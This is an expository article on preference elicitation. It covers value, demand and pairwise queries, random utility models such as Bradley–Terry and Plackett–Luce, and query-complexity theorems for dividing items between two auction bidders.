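# Preference elicitation for AI systems: learning what people want through queries and random utility models

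## What preference elicitation is, and how choices are modelled

Preference elicitation means asking people questions about what they want so that another person or a computer system can choose well on their behalf. An auctioneer does it before dividing goods among bidders, and a travel site does it before suggesting a flight. Companies that train chat assistants do it on a large scale by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied it, differing mainly over which questions to ask and how far to rely on the replies.

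Asking people to value every option is impractical when the number of options grows too fast. In an auction where bidders can buy several items together, a *bundle* is any set of items, and a bidder's *valuation* is the function that gives the bidder's value for every bundle. Adding up the values of single items does not yield the valuation. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of shoes. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth a fair amount together and very little apart, while two pairs may be worth less than the sum of their separate values to someone who needs only one. Each bundle may therefore need its own question. Each item is either in a bundle or not, so n items make 2^n bundles, including the empty one. Twenty items make 1,048,576 bundles. At ten seconds an answer, a bidder would need about four months of continuous answering,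 and one more item would double the time.

Bidders who face such a list name a few bundles and skip the rest. Blum and colleagues point out that these bidders waste effort on bundles they will not win and omit others they would have won, so the final division is worse than it could have been. Long lists of single options cause similar trouble. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia describe a "preference bottleneck" in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013), with airline itineraries as an example. They propose eliciting as little as possible while still deciding well. In *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (2015), Lu considers the burden of full rankings one reason why few organisations use the voting rules that theorists study, and adds that people may want to keep part of a ranking private.

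### Utility, values and rankings

*Utility* is a number that represents how much a respondent likes an *alternative*, an option to rank or choose between. Economists have long disagreed about how to interpret this number. An ordinal reading uses only the order of the utilities, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preference as 100, 2 and 1. A cardinal reading also uses the size of the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Hicks and Allen, extending an idea of Pareto's, argued in 1934 for excluding cardinal utility from economics, while Ramsey in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 worked out how to represent the strength of a preference numerically.

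The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits Ramsey with observing that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. Suppose a respondent prefers A to B and B to C. We can set the utility of A to 1 and that of C to 0, then offer a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If the respondent is indifferent at p = 0.8, B has a utility of 0.8; if at p = 0.2, its utility is 0.2. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the right decision can differ. A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5, so a system acting for the respondent should choose B over the toss if B's utility is 0.8, and the toss if it is 0.2. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) contains a similar reversal, in which two lotteries are worth 0.4 and 0.2 under one set of utilities, and 0.6 and 0.8 under another set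 with the same ranking.

Outside auctions, preference data still usually consists of rankings, because many researchers regard cardinal utilities as arbitrary or unrealistic to ask for. The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are for temperature, so a utility of 0.8 for one person and 0.5 for another does not show who would gain more. Auctions avoid this problem by measuring everything in money.

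### Three types of question

A *value query* asks how much a bundle of items is worth to the respondent, and the reply is a number. A *demand query* gives a price for each item and asks which bundle the respondent would buy. The reply is the bundle with the highest value minus total price. A *pairwise comparison* asks which of two alternatives the respondent prefers.

Suppose a bidder values a left shoe at $5, the right shoe at $5 and the pair at $60. Value queries on the three bundles return those three numbers. A demand query at $20 a shoe returns the pair, which leaves the bidder a surplus of $20. At $35 a shoe, it returns the empty bundle. A comparison between the pair and the left shoe returns the pair, but doesn't show that the bidder values it $55 more.

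Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) proved in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* that a modest number of demand queries can always reproduce a value query, even though the reply to a demand query contains no values. To find what a new item adds to a bundle, an auctioneer can price the items already in the bundle at zero, price all other items too high for the bidder to want, and search for the price at which the bidder stops taking the new item. Repeating this for each item gives the value of the whole bundle. However, reproducing a single demand query may take exponentially many value queries. Exceptions include bidders for whom items are substitutes, meaning that they still want an item when the prices of others rise. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) describes the same gap for many natural classes of valuation, under standard assumptions about computational hardness.

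The number of questions doesn't measure how hard each one is to answer. A telecoms company bidding for radio licences may know that a licence is worth less than its price without knowing how much less. *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) gives this as a reason to use demand queries in the early rounds of an auction, and some spectrum auctions start with them and let bidders report values only later. According to the paper, though, little formal research compares the mental effort that demand and value queries take. Pairwise comparisons take the least effort to answer. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that food scientists adopted them because tasters tire and judge better with few samples.

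### Exact answers and noisy answers

Two research traditions study these questions, and they make different assumptions about the person who answers. Computer scientists who work on query learning treat the respondent as an oracle who, when asked about a bundle, always gives its true value. They measure a task by its *query complexity*, the number of questions it needs, usually in the worst case, as a function of its size. They accept growth like n² but not 2^n. Learning theorists already knew value queries as "membership queries", and Blum and colleagues used this connection to prove, among other things, that some preferences with short descriptions take exponentially many questions to learn.

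The bidder acting as the oracle must know its values and report them honestly. Blum and colleagues justify assuming honesty by citing known payment rules under which a bidder does best by telling the truth. But these rules don't help a bidder who is unsure what a bundle is worth.

The other tradition begins with the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which considered observers who compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting and judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression an object makes fluctuates around a most common value, and that on each occasion the observer reports whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. The more consistently A beats B, the farther apart they lie on the scale, so they are close together if A wins only 55 times in 100.

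A *random utility model* is the general form of this idea. Each alternative j has an average utility u(j). At each choice chance adds a noise term e(j), and the respondent picks the alternative with the highest total, u(j) + e(j). The statistician sees only the choices and works back to the average utilities that make those choices most probable. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest version, Case V, the noise has the same spread σ for every alternative and is independent between them, which gives

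u(A) − u(B) = √2 × σ × z

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of times A wins. If A wins 80% of the time, z is 0.84 and the two alternatives lie 1.19σ apart.

Authors interpret the noise differently. Thurstone was describing one observer who judges many times, and he considered it a further assumption that the model also applies to a group whose members each judge once. The economist Daniel McFadden, who built on Thurstone, recalled in Access Magazine that he thought of a spread of tastes across a population, with people switching options as costs change. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, treat each voter's ranking as a noisy report of the alternatives' true scores. If each person answers only once, we can't tell from the data whether individuals are wavering or firmly disagree with each other.

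### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

The most widely used random utility model for pairs is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Ernst Zermelo devised it in 1929 for chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it again in 1952 for experiments such as taste tests. It gives each alternative a positive worth w, and

P(A preferred to B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Setting w = exp(u) turns this into a function of the difference in utility alone:

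P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability, so the data fix only the differences.

Bradley analyses a taste test of four versions of one food product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, and the fitted worths, scaled to sum to 1, were 0.1082, 0.5193, 0.2294 and 0.1431. The model gives the second version a probability of 0.5193 / (0.5193 + 0.1082), or 83%, of beating the first; it actually won 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the model still predicts that the third would win with probability 0.2294 / (0.2294 + 0.1431), or 62%. Bradley tested the model's fit statistically and found no reason to doubt it.

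The Bradley–Terry model can predict choices between pairs that people were never asked about, so it has fewer numbers to estimate. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate probability for every pair of n alternatives requires n(n − 1)/2 estimates, while the model requires only n − 1. For 100 alternatives, that is 99 numbers instead of 4,950. However, the model assumes that all preferences fit on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the probability that A beats C must be at least as high as either of the other two. No set of utilities can therefore reproduce a rock–paper–scissors cycle, in which C usually beats A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data is *misspecified*, meaning that it doesn't match how people actually decide.

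The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the same formula from pairs to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the respondent picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on, each time with probability proportional to worth. For three alternatives,

P(A, then B, then C) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C))

If Bradley's tasters had ranked all four versions, the most likely order under the fitted worths would have been second, third, fourth, first. Its probability is 0.5193 × 0.2294/0.4807 × 0.1431/0.2513, or about 14%. That is more than three times the probability of picking one of the 24 possible orders at random, but predicting this order for any one person would still usually be wrong.

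The Plackett–Luce model takes its name from two sources, which *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) identifies as Luce's choice axiom of 1959 and a derivation by Plackett in 1975. Luce's axiom is that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. In a standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the operator then adds a blue bus. If the two buses are equally attractive, the model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of driving falls from a half to a third even though the buses differ only in colour.

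Both models are random utility models in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Researchers chose this distribution largely because it gives the short formulas above, whereas normal noise leaves integrals that a computer must approximate. The choice hardly matters for pairs, where Bradley reports very similar results from the logistic and normal versions, but it can matter more for full rankings. In 2012, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia tested two sets of real rankings, one from an election and one of sushi, and found that a model with normal noise fitted better than Plackett–Luce once there was enough data. In 2013 they extended the approach to the General Random Utility Model, in which utilities also depend on attributes of the respondent and the alternative.

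### Three goals

The number of questions a system needs to ask depends on how it will use the answers. Learning a person's full preferences is the most demanding goal, because it requires knowing the value of every bundle or the rank of every alternative. A system that needs to make only one good decision for that person, such as picking a flight, can leave most of their preferences unknown. For a group decision, as in an election or an auction, the answers must also provide enough information to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

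Finding the best allocation can take far fewer queries than learning the bidders' valuations. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a collector will pay $100 for a complete set of items and at most $50 if any item is missing, while a rival bidder will pay at most $50 even for the whole set. No split can bring in more than $100, so the auctioneer can do no better than to give everything to the collector. With 20 items, establishing this takes 22 value queries: one for the collector's value for the full set, 20 for the collector's values for the sets with one item missing, and one for the rival's value for the full set. Learning both valuations completely would take about two million queries.

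Lu limits questions in the same way for a hiring committee whose members each rank the candidates. Once a candidate can no longer win, further questions about that candidate are unnecessary. Lu's method considers every way of completing the partial rankings to find the largest loss to the group that choosing each candidate could cause. It then recommends the candidate for whom this loss is smallest. In tests on real data, it needed only a fraction of the full rankings to find candidates with a small possible loss.

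Pooling answers from a group can also hide what its members want. Bradley retells an example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose pork from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the second chose it in 7 of 10. The fitted worth of that diet is 0.05 for the first judge and 0.53 for the second. The pooled figure, 0.25, describes neither judge, and a test on the pooled answers finds no significant difference between the diets. Thurstone had foreseen this problem, and thought it safe to treat a group like a single observer only if the group was not "split in some curious way".

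The two judges disagreed about a taste, which concerns what a person likes. A *moral preference* is a judgment about what should be done when the choice affects others, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. If a model of moral preferences is badly fitted, the harm falls on people who may never have answered a question.

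## Dividing goods between two bidders: preferences that take exponentially many questions

Blum and colleagues study an auction of n items with two bidders, the fewest for which the auctioneer has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. The first bidder has valuation f and gets a bundle S′, and the second has valuation g and gets the remaining items, S″. The auctioneer looks for the split with the largest total value, f(S′) + g(S″). The bidders answer every question truthfully, and since they can throw away what they don't want, an extra item never makes a bundle worth less.

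Blum and colleagues count questions and mostly ignore computing time, which can also be a problem. When many bidders each want one particular bundle, finding the best division is NP-hard even if the auctioneer knows every valuation, so computer scientists expect any method to be slow on some large cases.

The second bidder can also represent a whole marketplace. Suppose a buyer wants several items from sellers who offer package discounts. Blum and colleagues suggest imagining that the auctioneer has already bought everything and now decides which items the buyer should keep and which to return for a refund. Then f is the buyer's valuation and g(S″) is the refund on the returned items. The total is largest when the buyer keeps the bundle whose value exceeds its price by the most. Because of the package discounts, the refund on two items together can differ from the sum of their separate refunds,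 so the auctioneer must learn about the market's prices as well as the buyer's preferences.

### When one valuation is a simple sum

The problem is easy if one of the two valuations is linear, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values. The auctioneer asks the linear bidder for the value of each item, which takes n value queries. The auctioneer then uses those values as prices and asks the other bidder one demand query, which is which bundle they would buy at those prices. The best division gives them that bundle and gives the linear bidder the rest. Blum and colleagues credit this method to Noam Nisan.

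To see why, write w(S′) for the total that the linear bidder would pay for the items in S′, and w(all) for the total over all n items. The linear bidder receives everything outside S′, so

f(S′) + g(S″) = f(S′) − w(S′) + w(all)

The last term is the same for every split. The rest, value minus price, is what a bidder maximises in answering a demand query.

The bidder from the earlier example, who values a pair of shoes at $60, would buy the pair at $20 a shoe but nothing at $35 a shoe. So if a linear rival values each shoe at $20, the first bidder should get the pair, for a total value of $60. If the rival values each shoe at $35, the rival should get both, for a total of $70. With 20 items the method takes 21 questions, however complicated the first bidder's valuation is. In the marketplace reading, a linear market sells each item at a fixed price with no discounts, and the buyer answers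 the demand query by choosing what to buy at those prices.

### Lists of wanted bundles

Few valuations are linear, but many have a short description of another kind. A *DNF preference* is a list of wanted bundles T₁, T₂ and so on, each with a value. Any set of items is worth as much as the best listed bundle it contains:

f(S′) = the largest vᵢ among the listed bundles Tᵢ that lie inside S′

Blumrosen and Nisan give the example of a bidder who lists {a, b, c, d} at 5, {a, c} at 3 and {b} at 4. For this bidder {b, c, d} is worth 4, because the only listed bundle inside it is {b}. All four items are worth 5, even though the values of {a, c} and {b} sum to 7, because the bidder wants only one listed bundle and pays nothing extra for a second. The name comes from logic, where a formula in disjunctive normal form is a series of "and" clauses joined by "or". In the simplest version every listed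 bundle is worth $1, so a set of items is worth $1 if it contains a listed bundle and nothing otherwise. The hard examples below all use this version.

A short list can still take a great many value queries to discover. Angluin (1988) proved this in *Queries and Concept Learning*, and Blum and colleagues restate the proof using shoes. The n items are n/2 pairs of shoes, and the bidder will pay $1 for any bundle that contains at least one pair. The bidder's list also includes one bundle with a single shoe from each pair, where a separate coin toss decides between left and right for each pair.

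Suppose the auctioneer knows all of this except how the coins fell. Asking about a bundle that contains a pair reveals nothing, because the answer is always $1. A bundle without a pair holds at most one shoe of each kind, so it contains the odd bundle only if the two are identical. Each useful question therefore tests one of 2^(n/2) candidates, and finding the right one takes 2^(n/2−1) value queries on average. With 20 shoes, the list has 11 bundles, but completing it takes about 512 questions. With 100 shoes, it takes about 563 trillion.

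An auctioneer who only has to divide the shoes can ignore the odd bundle. If both bidders have preferences of this kind over the same pairs, the auctioneer gives each bidder one pair. Both are satisfied, and no split can be worth more than $2.

Blum and colleagues show that the problem stays easy when the auctioneer doesn't know which pairs each bidder wants. The auctioneer starts by asking the first bidder about every small bundle, which takes about n² questions. Suppose the first bidder wants two pairs, P and Q, that have no item in common. The auctioneer asks the second bidder to value all the items except those in P, and then all the items except those in Q. If either reply is $1, that split satisfies both bidders. If both replies are zero, every bundle on the second bidder's list must include an item from P and an item from Q. Only four pairs do so, and the list has at most one larger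 bundle, so the auctioneer can quickly learn the whole list. If the first bidder has no two separate pairs, the small bundles that bidder wants either number at most three or all share an item, and the auctioneer can learn the first bidder's list instead.

Once the auctioneer knows the first bidder's list of k bundles, it can settle the division with k + 1 value queries to the second bidder, whose valuation can take any form. The first bidder gains nothing from items beyond a listed bundle, so the second should get all the rest. The auctioneer therefore asks the second bidder to value the items left over from each listed bundle, and also the full set.

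### A grid on which the division itself is hard

Blum and colleagues made the division itself hard by constructing two bidders whose wants conflict, unlike those of two bidders who both want pairs of shoes. Their Theorem 1 shows that dividing goods between such bidders can require a number of value queries that grows exponentially in √n, even when the bidders' lists are short.

Suppose n = m² items form a grid with m rows and m columns. The row bidder will pay $1 for any complete row, and the column bidder will pay $1 for any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so no split can give both bidders what they want, and the best possible total with these preferences is $1.

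Now we toss a coin for each item. Let H be the set of items whose coins land heads and T the set whose coins land tails. We add H to the row bidder's list and T to the column bidder's list, again at $1 each. Since H and T have no item in common, the auctioneer can now satisfy both bidders by giving H to the row bidder and T to the column bidder. Each list has only m + 1 bundles, or 11 for a grid of 100 items.

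Blum and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows everything about this set-up except the results of the coin flips. Any lower bound they prove on the number of questions therefore also holds for an auctioneer who knows less.

1. The auctioneer gains nothing by asking the row bidder about a bundle that contains a complete row, because the reply is certain to be $1. A useful question must leave out at least one item from every row, and so at least m items in all.
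2. If the bundle contains no complete row, the row bidder values it at $1 only if it contains all of H. That requires every missing item to have landed tails. With at least m items missing, the chance is at most 1 in 2^m.
3. The same reasoning applies to the column bidder with heads and tails exchanged, so every useful question to either bidder has at most a 1 in 2^m chance of a positive reply.
4. The chance of at least one positive reply in the first q questions is therefore at most q/2^m. While all the replies are zero, the auctioneer has nothing to react to, so adapting the questions does not improve these odds.
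5. If the chance of success grows no faster than this, the expected wait for the first positive reply is at least half of 2^m.

There is one loose end, because an auctioneer might guess the right split without ever having heard a positive reply. The proof deals with this by making the auctioneer finish by asking both bidders to value their shares, which adds at most two questions. Since m = √n, any method needs at least

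½ × 2^√n − 2

value queries in expectation. For 100 items this is 510, and for 400 items it is 524,286. At ten seconds an answer, the smaller grid takes about an hour and a half and the larger one about two months.

Suppose the auctioneer offers the row bidder everything in the grid of 100 items except the main diagonal. The offer contains 90 items, while H contains only about 50, but the row bidder values it at nothing unless all ten coins on the diagonal landed tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

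The auctioneer can secure the first dollar of the total without asking anything, by giving all the items to either bidder. Only the second dollar is hard to secure, so on this grid even guaranteeing more than half the best total takes exponentially many value queries.

The bound depends on the auctioneer asking about one bundle at a time. Either bidder could instead list 11 bundles in a single message, and no further questions would be needed. Lahaie and Parkes (2004) acknowledge this in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, and argue that the advantage of queries is that bidders need not express their preferences in a format the auctioneer chooses. So Theorem 1 matters most for people who can judge a bundle when they see it but could not have described it beforehand.

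Blum and colleagues left open, in 2003 and again in 2004, whether roughly 2^√n questions are always enough when the lists are of modest length. For the grid, a number of questions on the order of 2^√n is typically enough. The auctioneer keeps offering the row bidder everything except one random item from each row until the reply is positive. Removing items one at a time from that bundle, and keeping out those that don't change its value, then reveals H.

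### Why prices on single items do not help

Demand queries can be far more powerful than value queries, but by Theorem 2 an auctioneer still cannot use prices to learn H from the row bidder.

Every bundle on the row bidder's list is worth $1, so at any set of prices the bidder buys the cheapest one, or nothing if they all cost more than $1. The reply is informative only if H is the cheapest. Suppose the auctioneer tries to make the rows expensive by charging 50 cents for one item in each row and nothing for the others. Every row then costs 50 cents, but H contains about half of the ten priced items and so costs about $2.50. H is cheaper than a row only if all ten priced items landed tails, which again has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

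The general proof considers each row separately. Whatever the prices, the heads in a row cost at least half as much as the whole row with probability at least ½, because any set of items and the rest of the row are equally likely to be the heads, and at least one of the two costs at least half. If the heads cost at least half in two or more rows, H costs at least as much as the cheapest row, and the auctioneer learns nothing. The tosses in different rows are independent, so the chance that fewer than two rows meet this condition is at most (m + 1)/2^m. The expected number of questions is therefore at least 2^m / (2(m + 1)), even if the auctioneer mixes demand and value queries. This bound is only about 47 for 100 items, but it is almost 25,000 for 400 items and about 17 million for 900.

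Researchers still use proofs with hidden sets. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) applies one to the problem of maximising a weighted product of the bidders' values. The resulting bound also holds when the auctioneer can ask both value and demand queries.

Theorem 2 assumes that each item has its own price and that a bundle costs the sum of those prices. The result changes if the auctioneer can price whole bundles. On the grid, the auctioneer could charge $1 for any bundle that contains a complete row and give away all the others. The row bidder's best purchase is then a free bundle that contains H. The auctioneer can remove items from it one by one, with a value query each time, and reach exactly H after at most 90 more questions in the grid of 100 items. In the rare case where H contains a complete row, the same approach works with the column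 bidder and T. Lahaie and Parkes proved that DNF preferences in general take only polynomially many questions of this kind. To learn a list of t bundles over n items, their method needs at most t + 1 rounds of pricing and about t × n value queries.

An auctioneer who sets a separate price on every bundle has to communicate as much as a bidder who states a full valuation. The rule on the grid fits in one sentence, but other bundle prices don't. Blumrosen and Nisan found a class of valuations for which auctions that list their bundle prices need exponentially long messages, while auctions that price single items need little communication. Nisan and Segal (2004) found in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries* that, for some valuations, demand queries take exponentially more communication than an unrestricted conversation would, even with bundle prices.

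### Small bundles and random splits

The bundles on the grid are large. A row has √n items, and H has about half of all the items. Theorem 3 shows that dividing the items becomes easy when every wanted bundle is small, meaning its size grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

The method consists of guessing. The auctioneer tosses a coin for each item to decide which bidder gets it, asks both bidders to value their shares, and repeats this many times before choosing the best split found. In the best division, the first bidder's value comes from some listed bundle T′ and the second bidder's from some listed bundle T″, and the two have no item in common. A random split is as good as the best one if every item of T′ goes to the first bidder and every item of T″ to the second. Where the other items go makes no difference. The 2003 version by Blum and colleagues limits each wanted bundle to log₂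 n items, so at most 2 log₂ n coins have to land the right way, and the chance of this is at least

(½)^(2 log₂ n) = 1/n²

With 16 items, log₂ n is 4. At most eight coins matter, so one random split succeeds with probability at least 1/256. After 1,177 random splits, the auctioneer has found a best division with probability at least 99%. That takes 2,354 value queries, whereas trying all 65,536 possible splits would take 131,072.

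The auctioneer never learns which bundles are on the lists, which can be far too long to write down. With 1,024 items and wanted bundles of ten items each, a single bidder's list could have more than 10²³ entries. The number of questions depends on the size of the bundles, not on how many there are. On the grid, by contrast, the lists have only √n + 1 entries but the bundles are large.

The coin tosses can even be replaced by a fixed set of splits, using what Moni Naor and Joseph Naor call universal sets.

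For any k items, a universal set includes all 2^k ways to divide them between the two bidders. With k = 2 log₂ n, at least one split in the set gives T′ and T″ to the right bidders. The construction uses a number of splits polynomial in n, and the auctioneer could write all the questions before meeting the bidders.

"Easy" and "hard" describe how the number of questions grows, so they can mislead for small problems. With 100 items and wanted bundles of at most six, the random method may take about 38,000 value queries to reach 99% certainty, far more than the grid's lower bound of 510. With 900 items and bundles of at most nine, the random method takes about 2.4 million queries, while the grid takes at least 537 million.

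### Valuations of any form

Theorems 1 and 2 concern bidders with short lists and an auctioneer limited to certain questions. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) allowed any valuations in which extra items never reduce a bundle's value, and let the bidders communicate in any way. They proved that finding the best division between two bidders can still require as much communication as one bidder's complete valuation, which is 2^n − 1 numbers for n items, or more than a billion for 30 items.

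Their proof pairs each valuation v with a "dual" valuation, under which a bundle is worth exactly what the first bidder would lose by giving it up. When bidders with these two valuations are paired, every split of the goods has the same total value. Suppose that two different valuations, v and v*, lead to the same conversation when each is paired with its own dual. Neither bidder can see the other's valuation, so the same conversation would also take place if v were paired with the dual of v*, or v* with the dual of v. The conversation ends in one split, which would have to be the best in both of these mixed cases, and that is possible only if v and v* are identical. Each valuation must therefore lead to a different conversation when paired with its dual, so there must be at least as many conversations as valuations.

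Settling for a fairly good division doesn't avoid the problem. An auctioneer who sells all the items as one lot to whichever of two bidders values it more always achieves at least half of the highest possible total value. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any larger share can take at least as many bits of communication as there are bundles containing half the items. That is 184,756 bits for 20 items and about 155 million for 30.

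They concluded that auctioneers can do better only if they know in advance that the bidders' preferences, or the probabilities of different preferences, are of some special kind. When the items are substitutes, for example, a modest amount of communication is enough to find the best division. If preferences only have diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds less to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, finding the exact best division still requires communicating exponentially many numbers. However, a simple procedure that gives each item in turn to the bidder who gains most from it achieves at least half the highest possible total value.

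All these bounds describe the worst case, and the grid's coin-tossed bundles don't describe any real bidder. *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002) tested several methods of choosing questions. As the number of items grew, the information these methods needed shrank toward zero as a fraction of what bidders would reveal by valuing every bundle. This is encouraging for auctioneers but consistent with Theorem 1, because a tiny fraction of the bundles can still require too many questions. For 400 items, 524,286 questions are a tiny fraction of the 2^400 possible bundles, but more than any bidder would answer.

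## Finding the best division without learning what each bidder wants

Finding the best division never takes more questions than learning both valuations exactly, and in the collector's auction it took far fewer. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because a valuation like the collector's may be too long to write down, in which case nobody could learn it quickly. Blum and colleagues call this "something of a cheat", so they looked for a preference that has a short description but is still hard to learn.

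### A preference with one exception

They found one in what they call *almost-threshold* preferences. The bidder will pay $1 for any bundle with at least a certain number of items, except for one bundle of exactly that size, which is worth nothing. A caterer might accept any seven or more of 16 dishes, apart from one set of seven that are all desserts. If S′ is the exception, then

h(S″) = 1 if S″ has at least as many items as S′ and is not S′ itself, and 0 otherwise

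The exception is enough to describe the whole preference, because its size is the threshold. Finding it takes many queries, because every other bundle of that size is worth $1 and asking about one rules out only that one. Blum and colleagues put the minimum for exact learning at C(n, ⌈n/2⌉ − 1) value queries, the number of bundles with just under half the items. For 16 items, that is 11,440 queries.

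By Theorem 4, dividing the items between two such bidders takes only 4 + log₂ n value queries, or eight for 16 items.

1. The auctioneer finds the first bidder's threshold by asking about bundles of different sizes and halving the range each time. This takes four questions, plus a fifth in case one of the bundles happened to be the exception.
2. The auctioneer picks three bundles of the threshold size and asks the first bidder about two of them. At most one of the three is the exception, so the replies identify two bundles, T and T′, that satisfy the bidder.
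3. The auctioneer asks the second bidder to value everything outside T. If the reply is $1, this split satisfies both bidders. If it is zero, the auctioneer gives T′ to the first bidder and the rest to the second without asking anything more.

The last step is safe because the second bidder can reject the items outside T for only two reasons. If those items are the second bidder's exception, the items outside T′ will satisfy that bidder, because they are a different bundle of the same size. If there are too few items outside T, no split can satisfy both bidders, since the first needs at least as many items as T contains, and $1 is the best possible total. The auctioneer does not need to find out which reason applies, and may finish without knowing either bidder's exception.

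### Angluin's algorithm

DNF preferences are much easier to learn exactly if the auctioneer can ask one more type of question. *Queries and Concept Learning*, the source of the shoe example, calls it an *equivalence query*. The auctioneer shows the bidder a complete guess at the list of wanted bundles, and the bidder either confirms it or replies with a counterexample, which is a bundle that the guess values wrongly.

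Angluin's algorithm starts with an empty list as its guess. Whenever the bidder gives a counterexample, the auctioneer removes its items one at a time, as on the grid, using one value query per item and putting back any item whose removal lowers the value. In the bundle that is left, removing any item would lower the value, which can be true only of a bundle on the bidder's list. The auctioneer adds this bundle to the guess and asks the bidder again whether the guess is right.

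Lahaie and Parkes extended the algorithm to lists whose bundles have different values, such as the earlier list of {a, b, c, d} at 5, {a, c} at 3 and {b} at 4. Suppose the bidder answers the empty guess by saying that {b, c, d} is worth 4. Removing b makes the bundle worthless, so the auctioneer keeps b. Removing c and then d leaves the value at 4, so the auctioneer drops both and records {b} at 4. The bidder next objects that {a, c, d} is worth 3, and the auctioneer reduces this bundle to {a, c} in the same way. The bidder then objects that all four items are worth 5, and the auctioneer finds that removing any of them lowers the value. The list is complete after ten value queries, and a fourth equivalence query confirms it.

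Each counterexample adds one bundle to the list. The list for the 100 shoes has 51 bundles, so the algorithm takes at most 52 equivalence queries and 5,100 value queries. Using value queries alone would take hundreds of trillions of them.

Few people could check a complete description of their own preferences. Angluin doubted that even an expert would answer equivalence queries correctly, and Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, describes these queries as a mathematical convenience. As a practical substitute, Angluin tests the guess on random bundles. If the guess is wrong for more than 1% of bundles, 459 random tests have at least a 99% chance of exposing an error. A guess that passes is probably approximately correct, which is the standard goal in much of machine learning.

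A guess about a bidder's preferences can be approximately correct but still useless for dividing the items. The row bidder on the 10-by-10 grid wants any complete row or the hidden set H. A guess that lists the ten rows and omits H is wrong only for bundles that contain all of H and no complete row. H has about 50 items, so a test bundle chosen by tossing a coin for each item has roughly a 1 in 2^50 chance of containing all of it. The guess would pass almost any such test, but an auctioneer who relied on it would miss the only split that satisfies both bidders. Blum and colleagues conclude that DNF preferences are easy to learn approximately, but that finding an optimal division by querying the bidders can still be hard.

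### When easy division implies easy learning

Theorem 6 identifies cases in which a quick division method also gives a quick method of exact learning. The auctioneer uses the division method to find counterexamples, so the bidder never has to answer an equivalence query.

Every bundle that Angluin's algorithm adds to the guess really is on the bidder's list, so a wrong guess can only be too short. The auctioneer therefore needs the answer to a *superset query*, which asks whether the guess covers every bundle that would satisfy the bidder and, if not, for one that it misses. To get the answer, the auctioneer invents a rival bidder whose preference is the *dual* of the current guess g:

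ĝ(S″) = 1 − g(all the items outside S″)

The imaginary rival is satisfied with a share only if the remaining items contain no bundle on the guess. Nisan and Segal's dual valuations follow the same idea. The auctioneer looks for the best division between the real bidder and the rival, calculating the rival's replies. If a split satisfies both, the real bidder's share is a satisfying bundle not covered by the guess. If no split does, the guess is complete. If finding the best division takes M value queries, answering a superset query takes M + 2.

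Corollary 7 uses this in Angluin's algorithm, which then learns a list of t bundles with at most about (t + 1)(M + 2) + t × n value queries. The result applies to any family of DNF preferences that still contains a list after some of the list's bundles are removed, as long as division between a member of the family and a dual is easy.

The corollary also implies that a preference that is hard to learn must be hard to divide against some rival. Two bidders who both want pairs of shoes are easy to satisfy. The division becomes hard if the first bidder's list stays the same but the second bidder is a shopkeeper who wants at least one shoe from every pair for a window display, which is the dual of wanting any pair. Any share that satisfies the shopkeeper leaves the first bidder without a complete pair, so the first bidder must get the odd bundle, which takes exponentially many value queries to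 find. Theorem 4 doesn't conflict with this, because it pairs almost-threshold bidders with each other, not with their duals.

### An auction that can stop early

Lahaie and Parkes replaced the equivalence query with the demand query, which bidders already answer in auctions. In their design, each bidder has a *bidding proxy*, a program that refines an estimate of the bidder's valuation using a method such as Angluin's.

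In each round, the auctioneer computes the division that would be best if the estimates were correct. The auctioneer then sets a price on every bundle for each bidder, which can simply be the bundle's estimated value, and offers the bidders their shares at those prices. Each bidder can accept or name a bundle they would rather buy. According to the estimates, the offered share was the bidder's best purchase, so if the bidder prefers another bundle, the estimate is wrong for at least one of the two. Value queries on both bundles show where the estimate is wrong, and the proxy uses a wrongly estimated bundle as a counterexample.

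If everyone accepts, the division has the highest possible total value, even if the estimates are still wrong. The total value of any division is the auctioneer's revenue plus the bidders' surpluses, where a surplus is value minus price. Each bidder has the largest surplus available at these prices, and the auctioneer has chosen the division with the largest revenue, so no other division can have a higher total.

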